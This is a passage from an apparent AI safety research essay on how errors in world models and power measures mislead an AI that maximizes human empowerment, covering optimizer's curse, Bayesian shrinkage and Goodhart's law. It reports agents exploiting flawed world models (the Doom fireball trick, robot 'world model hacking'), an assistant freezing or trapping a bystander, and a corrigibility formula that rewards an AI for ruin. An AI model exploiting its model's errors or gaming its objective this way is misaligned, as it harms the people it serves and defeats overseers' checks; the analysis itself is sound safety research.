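That gap alone wouldn't change the AI's choice, because it is the same for every action that doesn't affect the third person. But the AI can choose wrongly when an action does affect them. Suppose the third person has 3 bits, and an action raises the first person from 1 bit to 2 by taking everything the third person has. An AI that overlooks the third person calculates that P rises by 0.92, when it actually falls by 0.97. The strong protection for people with little power doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to people the AI has counted.

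The formulas assume a fixed set of people, but a program that recounted them at every step could also lose track of someone later. Losing the person with 0 bits would look like a gain of 1.53 bits, whether that person had died or moved out of range of the sensors. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be difficult, in very large settings, to decide who counts as human and how to value populations of different sizes.

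A recent dispute about population maps shows how data can omit people. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, compared such maps with records of how many people had to move when dams flooded their homes. They concluded that even the most accurate map underestimates the rural population by half.

That conclusion probably goes too far. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) object in *Billions uncounted?* that some residents had left long before the dams were finished, and that a few of the places were tiny, such as a German site where about 13 people still lived. The maps also tend to assign people from small settlements to the nearest larger one, which leaves the total unchanged. WorldPop, which makes one of the maps, replies in *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*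 that the differences largely disappear five kilometers beyond the reservoirs. The original researchers have since added a note to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, saying that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

For an AI that makes local decisions, however, a person recorded in the wrong place is effectively missing. If its map puts the villagers in a town five kilometers away, their valley appears empty, and flooding it appears to reduce nobody's power. The totals may also be too low, since Koebe and colleagues accept that censuses are known to undercount people in rural areas.

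### What happened to a bystander in Disempower-Grid

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang and three colleagues at the University of Washington, uses a test suite called Disempower-Grid, which places a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns to help only the user.

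The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained two kinds of assistant. One maximized the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and acted on it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps with its value when the assistant acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off.

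| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates count any loss to the bystander, however small, so an assistant whose effect was pure chance would score about 50%. Most of the rates therefore don't show that helping one person usually harms another. The 96% rate does, and the large differences in the last two rows show that the objective matters, because the layouts were the same for both objectives.

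In a recording of one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no use for that corner. An AI with an incomplete list of people could do the same damage by never helping someone missing from it.

When the assistants could freeze the bystander, the one that inferred the user's goal did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that the assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to do this because its calculation treated the bystander as moving at random. The bystander was in fact heading for a goal, but the false assumption happened to protect them, so errors in a model of human behavior don't always make things worse.

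Yang and her colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on another 110 layouts in which a person has to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of these, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected significantly more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

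The experiment did not test Heitzig and Potham's P. With either objective, the assistant needs information about what each bystander can do. The researchers think this may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

### When noise makes the estimate too low

The errors described so far mostly push estimates up, but the shape of P has the opposite effect. When the sum includes more than one person, P is concave, meaning it falls more when someone loses one bit of power than it rises when they gain one. So if the AI overestimates some people's power and underestimates others', the underestimates count for more, and P comes out too low on average.

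Suppose 100 people have 3 bits of power each, and the AI overestimates or underestimates each person's power by one bit, independently and with equal probability. Its estimate of P is then about 0.32 bits too low on average. With so many people, the average error is nearly the same for every action, so choosing the action with the highest estimate adds little upward bias. If the AI picks the highest-rated of ten equally good actions, its estimate for that action is still about 0.19 bits too low, because concavity lowers the estimate more than the optimizer's curse raises it.

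With only two such people, the highest of ten estimates is 0.93 bits too high. If the AI makes the same error about all 100 people at once, the highest estimate is almost always a full bit too high, because P rises by one bit when everybody's estimate does, and concavity only affects errors that differ between people.

A theorem from reinforcement learning shows how the balance shifts with the number of people. As ξ grows, P divided by ξ approaches the power of the least powerful person, so the AI comes close to picking the action with the highest minimum. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, proposed the same operation as a cure for overestimation. Their program keeps N separate estimates of each action, uses the lowest, and looks for the action whose lowest estimate is highest. If M actions are equally good and every error is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere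 between −τ and τ, the winning value is too high on average by

τ × (1 − 2t), where t is the product of i/(i + 1/N) for i = 1 to M.

With eight actions, the winning value is 0.78τ too high for a single estimate, 0.40τ too high for two and 0.13τ too high for three, but 0.06τ too low for four. The theorem also describes P at very high ξ if the N estimates are replaced with N equally powerful people. The top estimate is then biased upward by adding actions and downward by adding people.

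But people aren't equally powerful, and inequality weakens the effect. Independent errors of one bit lower the estimate of P by 0.16 on average when two people have 3 bits each, but by only 0.04 when one has 1 bit and the other has 5, because nearly all the weight is then on one person, which leaves little to average. So concavity helps least when an error about the weaker person does the most damage. It also acts only after the AI has calculated each person's power, and by then squaring the noisy capabilities has already raised the estimates.

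Estimates that are too low can also lead the AI to choose the wrong action. Suppose it can apply either action A, the familiar one, or action B, the novel one, to a large population of people with equal power. A would really give everyone 2 bits and B would give everyone 3. The errors are normal and independent between people, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits for A and 3 bits for B. Concavity lowers each estimate by about 0.35 times the square of the standard deviation, which makes the estimates 1.9 bits for A and −0.1 for B. The AI would choose A and rate B as slightly worse than doing nothing, although B is the best action available.

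Lan and colleagues observed a similar drawback in a small test where one path led to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When those rewards were good on average, a method that underestimates noisy options learned a worse policy than ordinary Q-learning, which overestimates them.

In the transport example, though, B's errors would hardly be independent. The main uncertainty about a new transport system is whether it will work at all. If the AI is wrong about this, it will be wrong in the same direction about everyone who uses the system.

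## When a strong optimizer finds the errors in its model

An AI that picks the highest of ten finished estimates tends to overrate its choice because of chance errors in the estimates. Choosing does not make those errors larger. But a planning AI rarely starts from a finished list. It builds a plan step by step, testing changes to the plan in its world model and keeping those that raise the estimate. Some changes raise the estimate because they improve the plan, and others because they lead to situations in which the world model is wrong. The AI can't tell the two apart, so it keeps both. Researchers call it model exploitation when a search raises the estimate through the model's errors. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search favors high estimates.

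Even when an AI chooses from a fixed list, picking the highest estimate favors the actions it knows least about, and if the list is long, it can be likely to choose one of these even when they are rare. Suppose an AI compares a million plans, none of which would change anyone's power. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of half a bit for most plans and three bits for 1,000 unusual ones. The highest estimate averages 2.4 bits among the ordinary plans and 9.7 bits among the unusual ones, so the AI will almost always choose an unusual plan. Yet a random sample of 100 plans has a 90% chance of containing no unusual ones.

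A search that builds its own plans can do more harm because, once it reaches an unusual situation, it can keep adjusting the plan there, and every change that increases the overestimate looks like an improvement. More search can then steadily reduce the power people actually get. When all estimates are equally noisy, by contrast, considering more options makes the AI overestimate its chosen plan by more but doesn't make the choice worse.

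### Why accuracy on past data gives little protection

Developers normally test a predictive model on data that they held back from training. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a case in which good predictions on those data give no assurance that it is safe to let the model guide decisions.

A decision maker chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum at a dose of t₀, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at a dose of 1. The data are unlimited, contain no noise and cover all doses evenly. An analyst fits a straight line that starts at zero, and its slope comes out as

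(1 + t₀)/2 × the maximum outcome.

Suppose t₀ is 0.99 and the maximum is 1. The line then predicts an outcome of 0.995 at the full dose, so the analyst chooses the full dose and gets 0. Yet the line accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes, and its mean squared error is only about 0.003. As t₀ moves closer to 1, the average error shrinks toward zero and the predicted outcome approaches the true maximum, but the outcome at the chosen dose is still 0.

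The dose could stand for the share of a person's affairs that an AI handles. Suppose the person's power grows with that share while they still make the few decisions that direct everything else, but collapses once the AI makes those too. An AI that fitted a line to past cases would recommend handing over everything.

This result is not due to chance, because new data would produce the same line. An analyst who used half of the data to choose the dose and the other half to evaluate it would get the same overestimate both times. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely when there is only one quantity to choose. They argue that realistic problems, which involve many quantities, leave more room for such errors in regions that the data barely cover.

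A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help, because flexible models need regularization, which keeps them from fitting noise by pulling uncertain estimates toward zero. In a second construction, an agency sends refugees to city A or city B. Their outcomes depend on one personal trait and not at all on the city. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so there is little evidence of how the trait affects outcomes in A. Regularization attributes half of the trait's effect to the trait itself and half to its combination with city B. The model's predictions for B are right, but its predictions for A include only half of the trait's effect. It therefore recommends A for everyone whose trait lowers their outcome, and predicts a gain that does not exist. This false gain averages about 0.2 times the strength of the trait's effect. It remains even as the average error goes to zero and models trained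 on separate data agree with one another.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real application, in which agencies use predictions to send refugees where they are most likely to find work. They trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees in 43 locations and built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The models still predicted employment gains of around 60%, while published studies of refugee matching had reported 22–75%. This shows that the method would have reported gains whether or not they were real, but it doesn't prove that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the two teams they had criticized produced new estimates that don't depend on such a model, to provide stronger evidence for the gains.

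Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported a benefit from decisions based on an estimated model, 53 calculated the benefit with a model of the same kind, and 35 of those used the same model that was used to make the decisions. The most common justification was predictive accuracy.

A safer check uses only past cases in which someone made the decision the new method recommends, and gives more weight to cases where that decision was rarer. It needs no predictions, but with 43 locations, few cases match, so the result is very imprecise. The check is even harder to apply to human power because it needs recorded outcomes, and there are none for goals people never pursued.

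### An agent trained inside its own model of *Doom*

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed what happens when a search runs freely inside a flawed model. They used a scenario from the shooting game *Doom* in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

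Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They trained a neural network model on these recordings to predict what the screen would show next and whether the player would die. The agent then trained only inside this model. An evolutionary method tried many settings of the agent's 1,088 parameters and favored those that kept it alive longest.

In early trials, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the agent had reached states unlike those in the recordings, and that the model's predictions for these unfamiliar states were wrong. The agent could also read the model's internal state, which they compare to seeing a game engine's memory as well as the screen.

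To make such tricks harder, they added randomness to the model's predictions, controlled by a parameter called temperature. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 real games. The table gives average scores and their standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
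| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

Someone who chose the temperature by the score inside the model would have picked 0.10 and gotten an agent that did slightly worse than random moves in the real game. Exploitation explains only part of that failure. At 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any behavior looked perfect and the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. The best agent came from a model that was harder than the real game and underestimated the agent's score. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only because they could measure scores in the real game.

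The experiment is old and used small networks and one simple task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts it as one of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them.

### What has changed since 2018

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far exploitation can be avoided. It compares policies, meaning complete rules for choosing actions, and calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true. The paper proves that when an AI can vary its policy continuously, any model that doesn't rate all policies as equal either ranks them all correctly or reverses some pairs. A model that ranks policies incorrectly therefore can't err only by rating some unequal policies as equal. It can reverse pairs even among nearly optimal policies.

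The theorem doesn't say how large the reversals are, and small ones may not matter. A second result therefore gives a safe horizon, the longest planning horizon that guarantees there will be no large reversal. Suppose each time step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the predicted probabilities of the next state are never off by more than δ in total. Then the model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction, as long as the horizon is at most

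H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is 11 steps. Planning about 100 steps ahead with the same guarantee would require the model's largest error to be 100 times smaller, or 0.01%.

Heitzig and Potham's robot used a discount factor of 0.99 for long-term power, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps. The formula covers the worst case, so most models of a given accuracy will do better. But it assumes the rewards are known, and an AI that maximizes human power has to calculate even the current value of P from its world model. An error in the model can therefore distort the AI's estimates of both where a plan leads and how much power people would have there.

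Training inside world models now works much better than it did in 2018, mainly in robotics, where real trials are slow and expensive. The exploits have also become less obvious. *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model predicting a successful grasp when the real robot fails, so the robot gets credit for a failed attempt. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports what it calls world model hacking. A small error about depth or contact can turn a near miss into a predicted success, so further training may raise the success rate in the model and lower it in reality. Yet many of the trained policies worked well on the real robot even when the predictions had looked wrong. *HaWMPO* (2026) also warns that robots can learn to exploit a model's biases, and it adjusts the training to limit the effect.

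*GroundedDream* (2026) tested policies on a real two-armed robot that righted bottles, grasped pens, stacked cups and inserted test tubes. Training in a world model corrected for physical accuracy raised the average success rate by 20 percentage points over the starting policy, while the same training in an uncorrected model raised it by 8. So training in a flawed world model can now improve a policy on average, whereas the agents trained at low temperatures in *Doom* learned nothing useful.

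Sometimes there is little sign that a planner is exploiting its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on the Acrobot Swingup task and found only small differences, probably because the program planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, after observing what had actually happened. An AI that protects people's long-term power can also replan often, but it has to plan far ahead.

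The remaining errors may lie where they do the most damage. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examines three published families of world models on 26 Atari games. The test replaces predicted pairs of frames with real ones and records how the predicted score changes. The errors in the score concentrate at the moments when the player earns a reward or the game ends, so a model can get almost every frame right and still be wrong about who wins. In a person's life, the corresponding moments would be when they gain or permanently lose an option, for example by signing a contract they can't leave. Such moments are rare in any data set, but an estimate of power depends heavily on them.

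The most common defense is to penalize plans for which the model's predictions are uncertain. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to repair the model instead. In its example, an agent in a maze has a world model that wrongly predicts it can pass through walls. A person asked which of two predicted routes is better at reaching the goal may choose the one through a wall because it is shorter, which reinforces the error. *RENEW* therefore asks which route is more realistic, and the person will reject the one through the wall. With 1,600 such comparisons, focused on the parts of the model that were least certain, the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. It reached 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly.

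The test used a program instead of people to make the comparisons, and it measured the model's accuracy, not whether an agent still exploited the model. For human power, it is still useful to distinguish how realistic a predicted future is from how good it looks. People who rate predicted futures by how empowering they look could reward the plans that depend on a mistake in the model. Judging realism would be the better task, but it is much harder here than in a maze, where everyone knows that walls are solid. Few people can tell whether a new transport system would leave a town better connected in ten years.

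### Plans that empower people only in the model

In the earlier example of three actions, reorganizing local transport was a single action with one noisy estimate. A planning AI could vary the routes, prices, ticket system and passenger training, and each variation is another chance to find a mistake in its model of how people behave.

Suppose the AI can choose how many destinations the system offers, and a passenger currently has one goal, which is already satisfied. In the past data, people had at most ten destinations and reached any one they wanted with probability 0.9. In the world model, this probability stays at 0.9 however complicated the system becomes. In fact, beyond ten destinations it is inversely proportional to their number, so with 20 destinations it is 0.45. Ignoring discounting and using ζ = 2, the passenger's individual power is as follows.

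| Destinations | Estimated power (bits) | True power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

The model fits the past data perfectly. An AI that could offer only ten destinations would do no harm, but as it can offer more, it becomes more confident and the passenger has less power. The model of choice in Heitzig and Potham's menu example would avoid this mistake because it predicts that people choose worse from long lists. A model learned from data might still make it if the data contain no long lists.

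Side effects create a similar problem. Imagine ten ways to improve a region's farms, each of which directly gives people 3 bits of power and later takes away 2. For nine of them, the AI's world model includes the later loss, such as a tax or a loss of land. The tenth uses up the groundwater, which the model leaves out. The AI estimates the first nine at 1 bit each and the tenth at 3, so it drains the groundwater. If losing the groundwater actually took away 4 bits, the AI would make the same choice and leave people 1 bit worse off than before, even though its estimates for the ten plans would be only 0.4 bits too high on average. When two plans have the same direct benefits and do equal harm, the AI will always prefer the one whose harm falls on something missing from its model.

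### Wishful thinking and feedback

Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" models and "wishful thinking" but don't explain how they would arise. One way is through the developers' choice of model. If a company builds ten equally accurate world models and keeps the one in which its AI appears to empower people most, its choice is subject to the optimizer's curse. The same can happen when it chooses the level of detail or the list of goals. This can occur even if nobody wants a false model, as long as someone treats a high estimate of human power as a sign that the system works.

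The AI also helps to produce the data it learns from. In Heitzig and Potham's diagram of the system, the AI's actions affect an environment with people in it, and observations of that environment feed back into the world model and the model of human behavior. Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe this effect, known as performativity, in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Their example is a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users like. They expect the effect to grow as AI systems gain more influence over the world.

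Suppose a person can attain each of ten goals alone with probability 0.9, which gives them about 3 bits of power. An AI then does the work for them for several years. They get out of practice, and their probability of succeeding alone drops to 0.5, which would leave them with 1.3 bits. But since they no longer try anything alone, the AI gets no new data to correct its old estimate. If it considers leaving them to manage without its help, it will overestimate their power by 1.7 bits.

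Feedback can also make a mistaken prediction come true. If an AI wrongly predicts that people can't manage their own money, it may take over their finances. They may then lose the skill, and later data would confirm the prediction. The model would now be accurate, but people would have lost power because of its earlier error. Heitzig and Potham suggest counterfactual querying as a possible remedy, which roughly means asking the model what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. This addresses self-fulfilling predictions, but it would not supply the missing data about what people can still do alone.

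### Does power resist Goodhart's law?

All these examples involve model error. Heitzig and Potham's other reason to keep β finite is measure error. Their formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power that people care about, and full maximization could push those aspects to bad values. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes it.

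An error in the world model and an error in the reward can lead to the same choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would have reversed it too. Someone who sees only that an AI chose a harmful plan therefore can't tell which error was responsible. But some reversals can only come from a wrong reward. If an AI should be rewarded simply for pressing the left button and not the right one, a wrong reward can make it press the other button, but a wrong world model can't, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens after the press.

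Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that power is unusually safe from Goodhart's law. Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for similar intermediate steps. Whether someone wants to write novels or cure a disease, it helps to stay alive, learn and acquire resources. He concludes that, over a long enough horizon, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals begin along the same path. Because empowerment measures progress along that path, he argues, an AI that maximizes a person's empowerment will serve the person's goals without having to know them. He adds that experiments show the plans converging quickly compared with a human lifetime, and that using an approximation of empowerment should not change the result for the worse.

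Different goals plausibly converge on health, knowledge and money, but only in the early part of a plan. A novelist eventually has to spend her savings on time to write. Commenters on Cannell's essay object that an AI maximizing someone's power would have them accumulate resources and never use them. Cannell replies that a long-term view does favor saving, and proposes that the AI also learn people's actual values to cover the short term. This is sensible, but it partly abandons the claim that power is enough. He also accepts that an AI with this objective might seek to reduce the biological population after people have moved their minds into computers. People who value having children for its own sake would call that a large error in the measure.

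Even if most goals converge on power, a given formula may not measure that kind of power. Klyubin's empowerment, which Cannell uses, ranked seven working switches above four attainable goals. Cannell could answer that this case covers only three time steps and his argument concerns longer horizons, but he raises a harder case himself. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and since you could physically type it, a naive measure of empowerment counts the money as yours. Cannell's solution is to count only what a person could feasibly do. That removes the measure error but allows model error, because the AI now needs an accurate model of human abilities.

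The evidence for quick convergence is mixed. Cannell cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and two colleagues in which an assistant tries to help a leader through a small maze by increasing the leader's choices. With a long planning horizon, the assistant opens a door and gets out of the way so the leader can reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a short horizon, it blocks the leader's path because the tunnel offers few choices. The argument therefore needs long horizons, which require a far more accurate model, as the safe horizon shows. Planning further ahead may reduce measure error while increasing the damage model error can do.

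Max Harms, another researcher, had a worse experience with a formula for power. In 2024 he proposed building AI whose only aim is corrigibility, which means letting people correct it and shut it down. He tried to express this aim as maximizing a measure of human power. His formula starts with how good the outcome would be, by a person's values, if the person's action expressed those values. It then subtracts how good the outcome would be, by the same values, if the action expressed other, randomly drawn values. The difference was supposed to measure how much the person's choices matter.

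In 2025 Harms admitted that the formula would reward an AI for ruining the world. The formula subtracts one term from another. In the first term, the person's action generally doesn't match the values the person really has in the imagined situation, while in the second term it does. An AI that can recognize a match can therefore raise its score by obeying when there is none and making everything as bad as possible when there is one. Suppose serving someone's values is worth 1 to them, serving unrelated values is worth 0 on average, and ruin is worth −1. An obedient AI then scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the ruinous one scores 1 − (−1) = 2. In real life, people's actions mostly express their values, so ruin would be the normal result.

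This error was entirely in the measure, and a perfect world model would have made it more dangerous. Harms wrote that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the error, and he recommended discarding the formula. Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't have this flaw, because it contains no such subtraction and an increase in any person's capability for any goal can only raise it. But Harms's case is evidence that a measure isn't robust just because it measures power. Its robustness depends on the formula, and experts can overlook a fatal mistake even in a short one.

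Even if Cannell is right about all of this, and someone finds a formula on which all reasonable goals converge, a plan with a high estimate might still not give people power. Having power by that measure would be good for them, but the estimate could be wrong. The agent in *Doom* was trying to survive, which is as convergent as a goal can be, and its score measured survival exactly. At the lowest temperature, its model still predicted that it would survive more than ten times as long as it did.

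Cannell's answer to worries about approximation is "Not really". He grants that bad approximations exist, but thinks developers are less likely to use them and that they would hamper a selfish AI just as much as one that empowers people. However, the two AIs would get different feedback. An AI that overrates its own power will find out when it tries to use that power and fails. If it overrates someone else's power, that person is the one who fails, perhaps years later and while pursuing a goal the AI never knew they had.

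## Correcting each estimate before comparing actions

Smith and Winkler proposed the standard remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is to treat an estimate as evidence about an action's value, not as the value itself. Before seeing an action's estimate, the AI has a prior belief about how much actions of that kind change human power. It combines this prior with the estimate using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. It then picks the action with the highest posterior mean, which is the average true effect given both. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls this remedy "rather straightforward".

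### Shrinking the estimates of three actions

Suppose the true effects of actions vary around a prior mean of 0 with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate V has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the posterior mean is

V × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The fraction is never more than 1, so the formula shrinks V toward zero, and it shrinks V further when the error is larger.

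In the running example, the AI can repair a person's car (A), reorganize local transport (B) or do nothing (C). Here τ is 1 bit, so about two thirds of actions leave the person with between half and twice as many attainable goals as before.

| Action | Estimate (bits) | Error (bits) | Share of the estimate kept | Posterior mean (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | +2 | 0.5 | 80% | +1.6 |
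| B (novel) | +3 | 3 | 10% | +0.3 |
| C (nothing) | 0 | none | all | 0 |

The ranking of A and B reverses, though B still has about an 11% chance of being the better action. To overtake A, B would need an estimate above 16 bits, which would mean more than 65,536 times as many attainable goals.

The reversal happens because the errors differ in size. The formula would shrink equally noisy estimates with the same prior in the same proportion.

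Shrinkage improves both the forecast and the choice here. Suppose the AI faces many such decisions, each with one action whose estimate is as noisy as A's, one whose estimate is as noisy as B's, and the option of doing nothing, and the true effects follow the prior. If it chooses by the raw estimates, it expects 1.52 bits on average but gets 0.36. If it chooses by the posterior means, it both expects and gets an average of 0.43 bits.

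### Why the expected disappointment is zero

Unlike actions with a raw estimate of 1 bit, actions with a posterior mean of 1 bit are truly worth 1 bit on average. The AI needs to compare posterior means because it doesn't know the true values when it decides.

Any set of estimates the AI might see determines every action's posterior mean, and therefore which action has the highest one. Given those estimates, the expected true value of that action equals its posterior mean, by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so it is zero overall.

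This zero is an average over all the situations the prior allows for. Suppose three actions are all worthless, the errors have a standard deviation of one bit, and τ is 1. The highest posterior mean then averages 0.42 bits, so the AI is still too optimistic, though only half as much as without the correction. Situations in which the actions are better than the prior mean offset this excess, but not if the AI lives in a world where most actions are worse than its prior implies.

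### The number of actions compared

The formula has no term for the number of actions the AI compared. B's posterior mean is 0.3 bits whether B is one of three actions or the best of a million. This seems to contradict the fact that the top estimate rises as the AI compares more actions.

The statistician A. P. Dawid pointed out this puzzle in 1994, and Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated it with simulated drug trials. Each run had ten drugs, whose true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and whose measurement errors had a standard deviation of 2. In 500 runs Senn picked a drug at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. The selected drugs had higher measurements, but a drug with a given measurement was about equally good on average in both groups. Each extra unit of measured effect went with 0.19 units of true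 effect among the random drugs and 0.20 among the selected ones, compared with the 0.2 given by the formula.

Senn explains that someone who can state the prior's mean and spread already knows the whole population of drugs, so the other nine measurements add nothing. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, a 2025 review of the debate, reports that earlier studies agree that the immunity to selection comes from priors that treat the true effects as independent of one another. A prior that rates effects of every size equally plausible offers no protection, because it leaves every estimate unchanged. Yekutieli (2008) shows in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* that an analysis with such a prior has to adjust for selection separately.

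An AI doesn't know the whole population of actions, so a hierarchical model is more realistic. It groups similar actions into a class and treats the class's average effect as unknown too, so evidence about one action also bears on the others in the class. According to Gelman's *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler's paper and his own 2007 paper both used hierarchical models, though the two teams worked independently.

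Suppose B is one of ten schemes for reorganizing transport, each estimated with an error of 3 bits, and half of the prior variance lies between classes and half within them. If the estimates for the other nine schemes also average 3 bits, B's posterior mean rises from 0.3 to 1.1 bits. If the other nine average −3 bits, B's mean falls to −0.6 bits, and doing nothing is better.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely for ten estimates from the same world model. Measured results from nine schemes that cities had tried would be far more useful.

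Someone also has to decide how much of the variance lies between classes, and Senn finds the influence of that decision disturbing. In his example, a drug has a measured effect of 3 while related drugs average 1. With 99 related drugs, the drug's posterior mean under his formula can be between 1.0 and 2.2, depending on how the variance is divided.

### Would an ideal Bayesian AI escape the curse?

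*AISC team report*, from the research program AI Safety Camp, sets out the case that correcting each estimate first would remove the optimizer's curse. An agent whose beliefs captured all the available information would foresee any overestimate, so maximizing its expected value would be the best it could do with that information. For an AI that maximizes human power, the argument requires that the AI has a sound prior over effects on power, knows how large its errors are, includes the truth among the hypotheses it considers, and computes the posterior exactly.

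The conclusion follows from the premises, but the report itself expresses doubt that a real agent could satisfy them. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, shares that doubt. Demski had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem of selecting on a noisy measure, but Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) withdraws that claim.

An AI that misjudges its errors shrinks its estimates by the wrong amount. If it believes its estimate of B is as precise as its estimate of A, it shrinks the estimate of B only to 2.4 bits and chooses B, and the expected disappointment is 2.1 bits. But the AI still prefers A as long as it puts B's error above about 0.94 bits, which is less than a third of the true figure.

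The shape of the error distribution can matter even more than the size of the errors. Suppose the errors in an AI's estimates usually have a standard deviation of half a bit, but in 5% of cases the calculation fails and the standard deviation is 10 bits. The posterior mean is then 1.56 bits for an estimate of 2 bits, but only 0.78 for an estimate of 4. For an estimate of 8 it is 0.08, because such a high number almost certainly comes from a failed calculation. An AI that assumed all errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a bit would shrink the 8 only to 6.4 and would choose that action over nearly any other.

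An AI can learn about its errors from experience. Demski recommends calibration, which means adjusting estimates so that they are not too high or too low on average at any level. If an AI's 3-bit estimates have often turned out to be worth 1 bit, it should lower them. Bayesian updating alone doesn't guarantee calibration, because a wrong prior can keep estimates biased even as evidence accumulates. Calibration also requires many cases with known outcomes, so it does little to correct extreme estimates, which are rare. For human power, the AI could check whether people attain the goals they actually pursue, which would test part of its estimate.

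The premise about hypotheses fails if every world model the AI considers leaves out the same thing, such as groundwater. Averaging over the models can't restore the missing part. In the comments on Demski's post, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, accepts that the truth has to be among the hypotheses. But he argues that designers can ensure this for human preferences by defining them as whatever a certain procedure constructs. Designers could define human power by a formula in the same way. That would settle what the AI should estimate, but not whether a new bus route will work, or whether the formula captures the power people care about.

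The true hypothesis may have little influence on the decision. Demski points out that an AI maximizing an average may accept a terrible result under one hypothesis in exchange for gains under the others, so the true hypothesis is guaranteed to affect the decision only if its weight is above one half. Armstrong replies that this holds only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something essential is very bad, the AI has a reason to protect it under every hypothesis.

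Heitzig and Potham's score has this property. Suppose L is currently 3 bits, and a plan would raise it to 4 under most world models but lower it to 0 under one. If the AI averages over world models in the way the formula for Q averages over next states, it rejects the plan whenever the pessimistic model has a weight above 1/15. An AI that averaged L directly would reject the plan only if that weight were above 1/4. So Armstrong's reply has some force here, but if the pessimistic model were true and had a weight of 5%, the AI would still accept the plan.

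An AI with a large world model can't compute posterior means exactly, and approximating them brings the curse back. If a million plans have the same posterior mean and the AI computes each one with an independent, normally distributed error of 0.2 bits, the plan with the highest computed value will seem almost one bit better than it is. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly objected that the correction only produces new estimates with the same problem. The AI can shrink the new estimates too, and each round helps if it knows how large the remaining errors are, but at some point it has to rely on a calculation it has not corrected.

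### Where a prior over effects on power could come from

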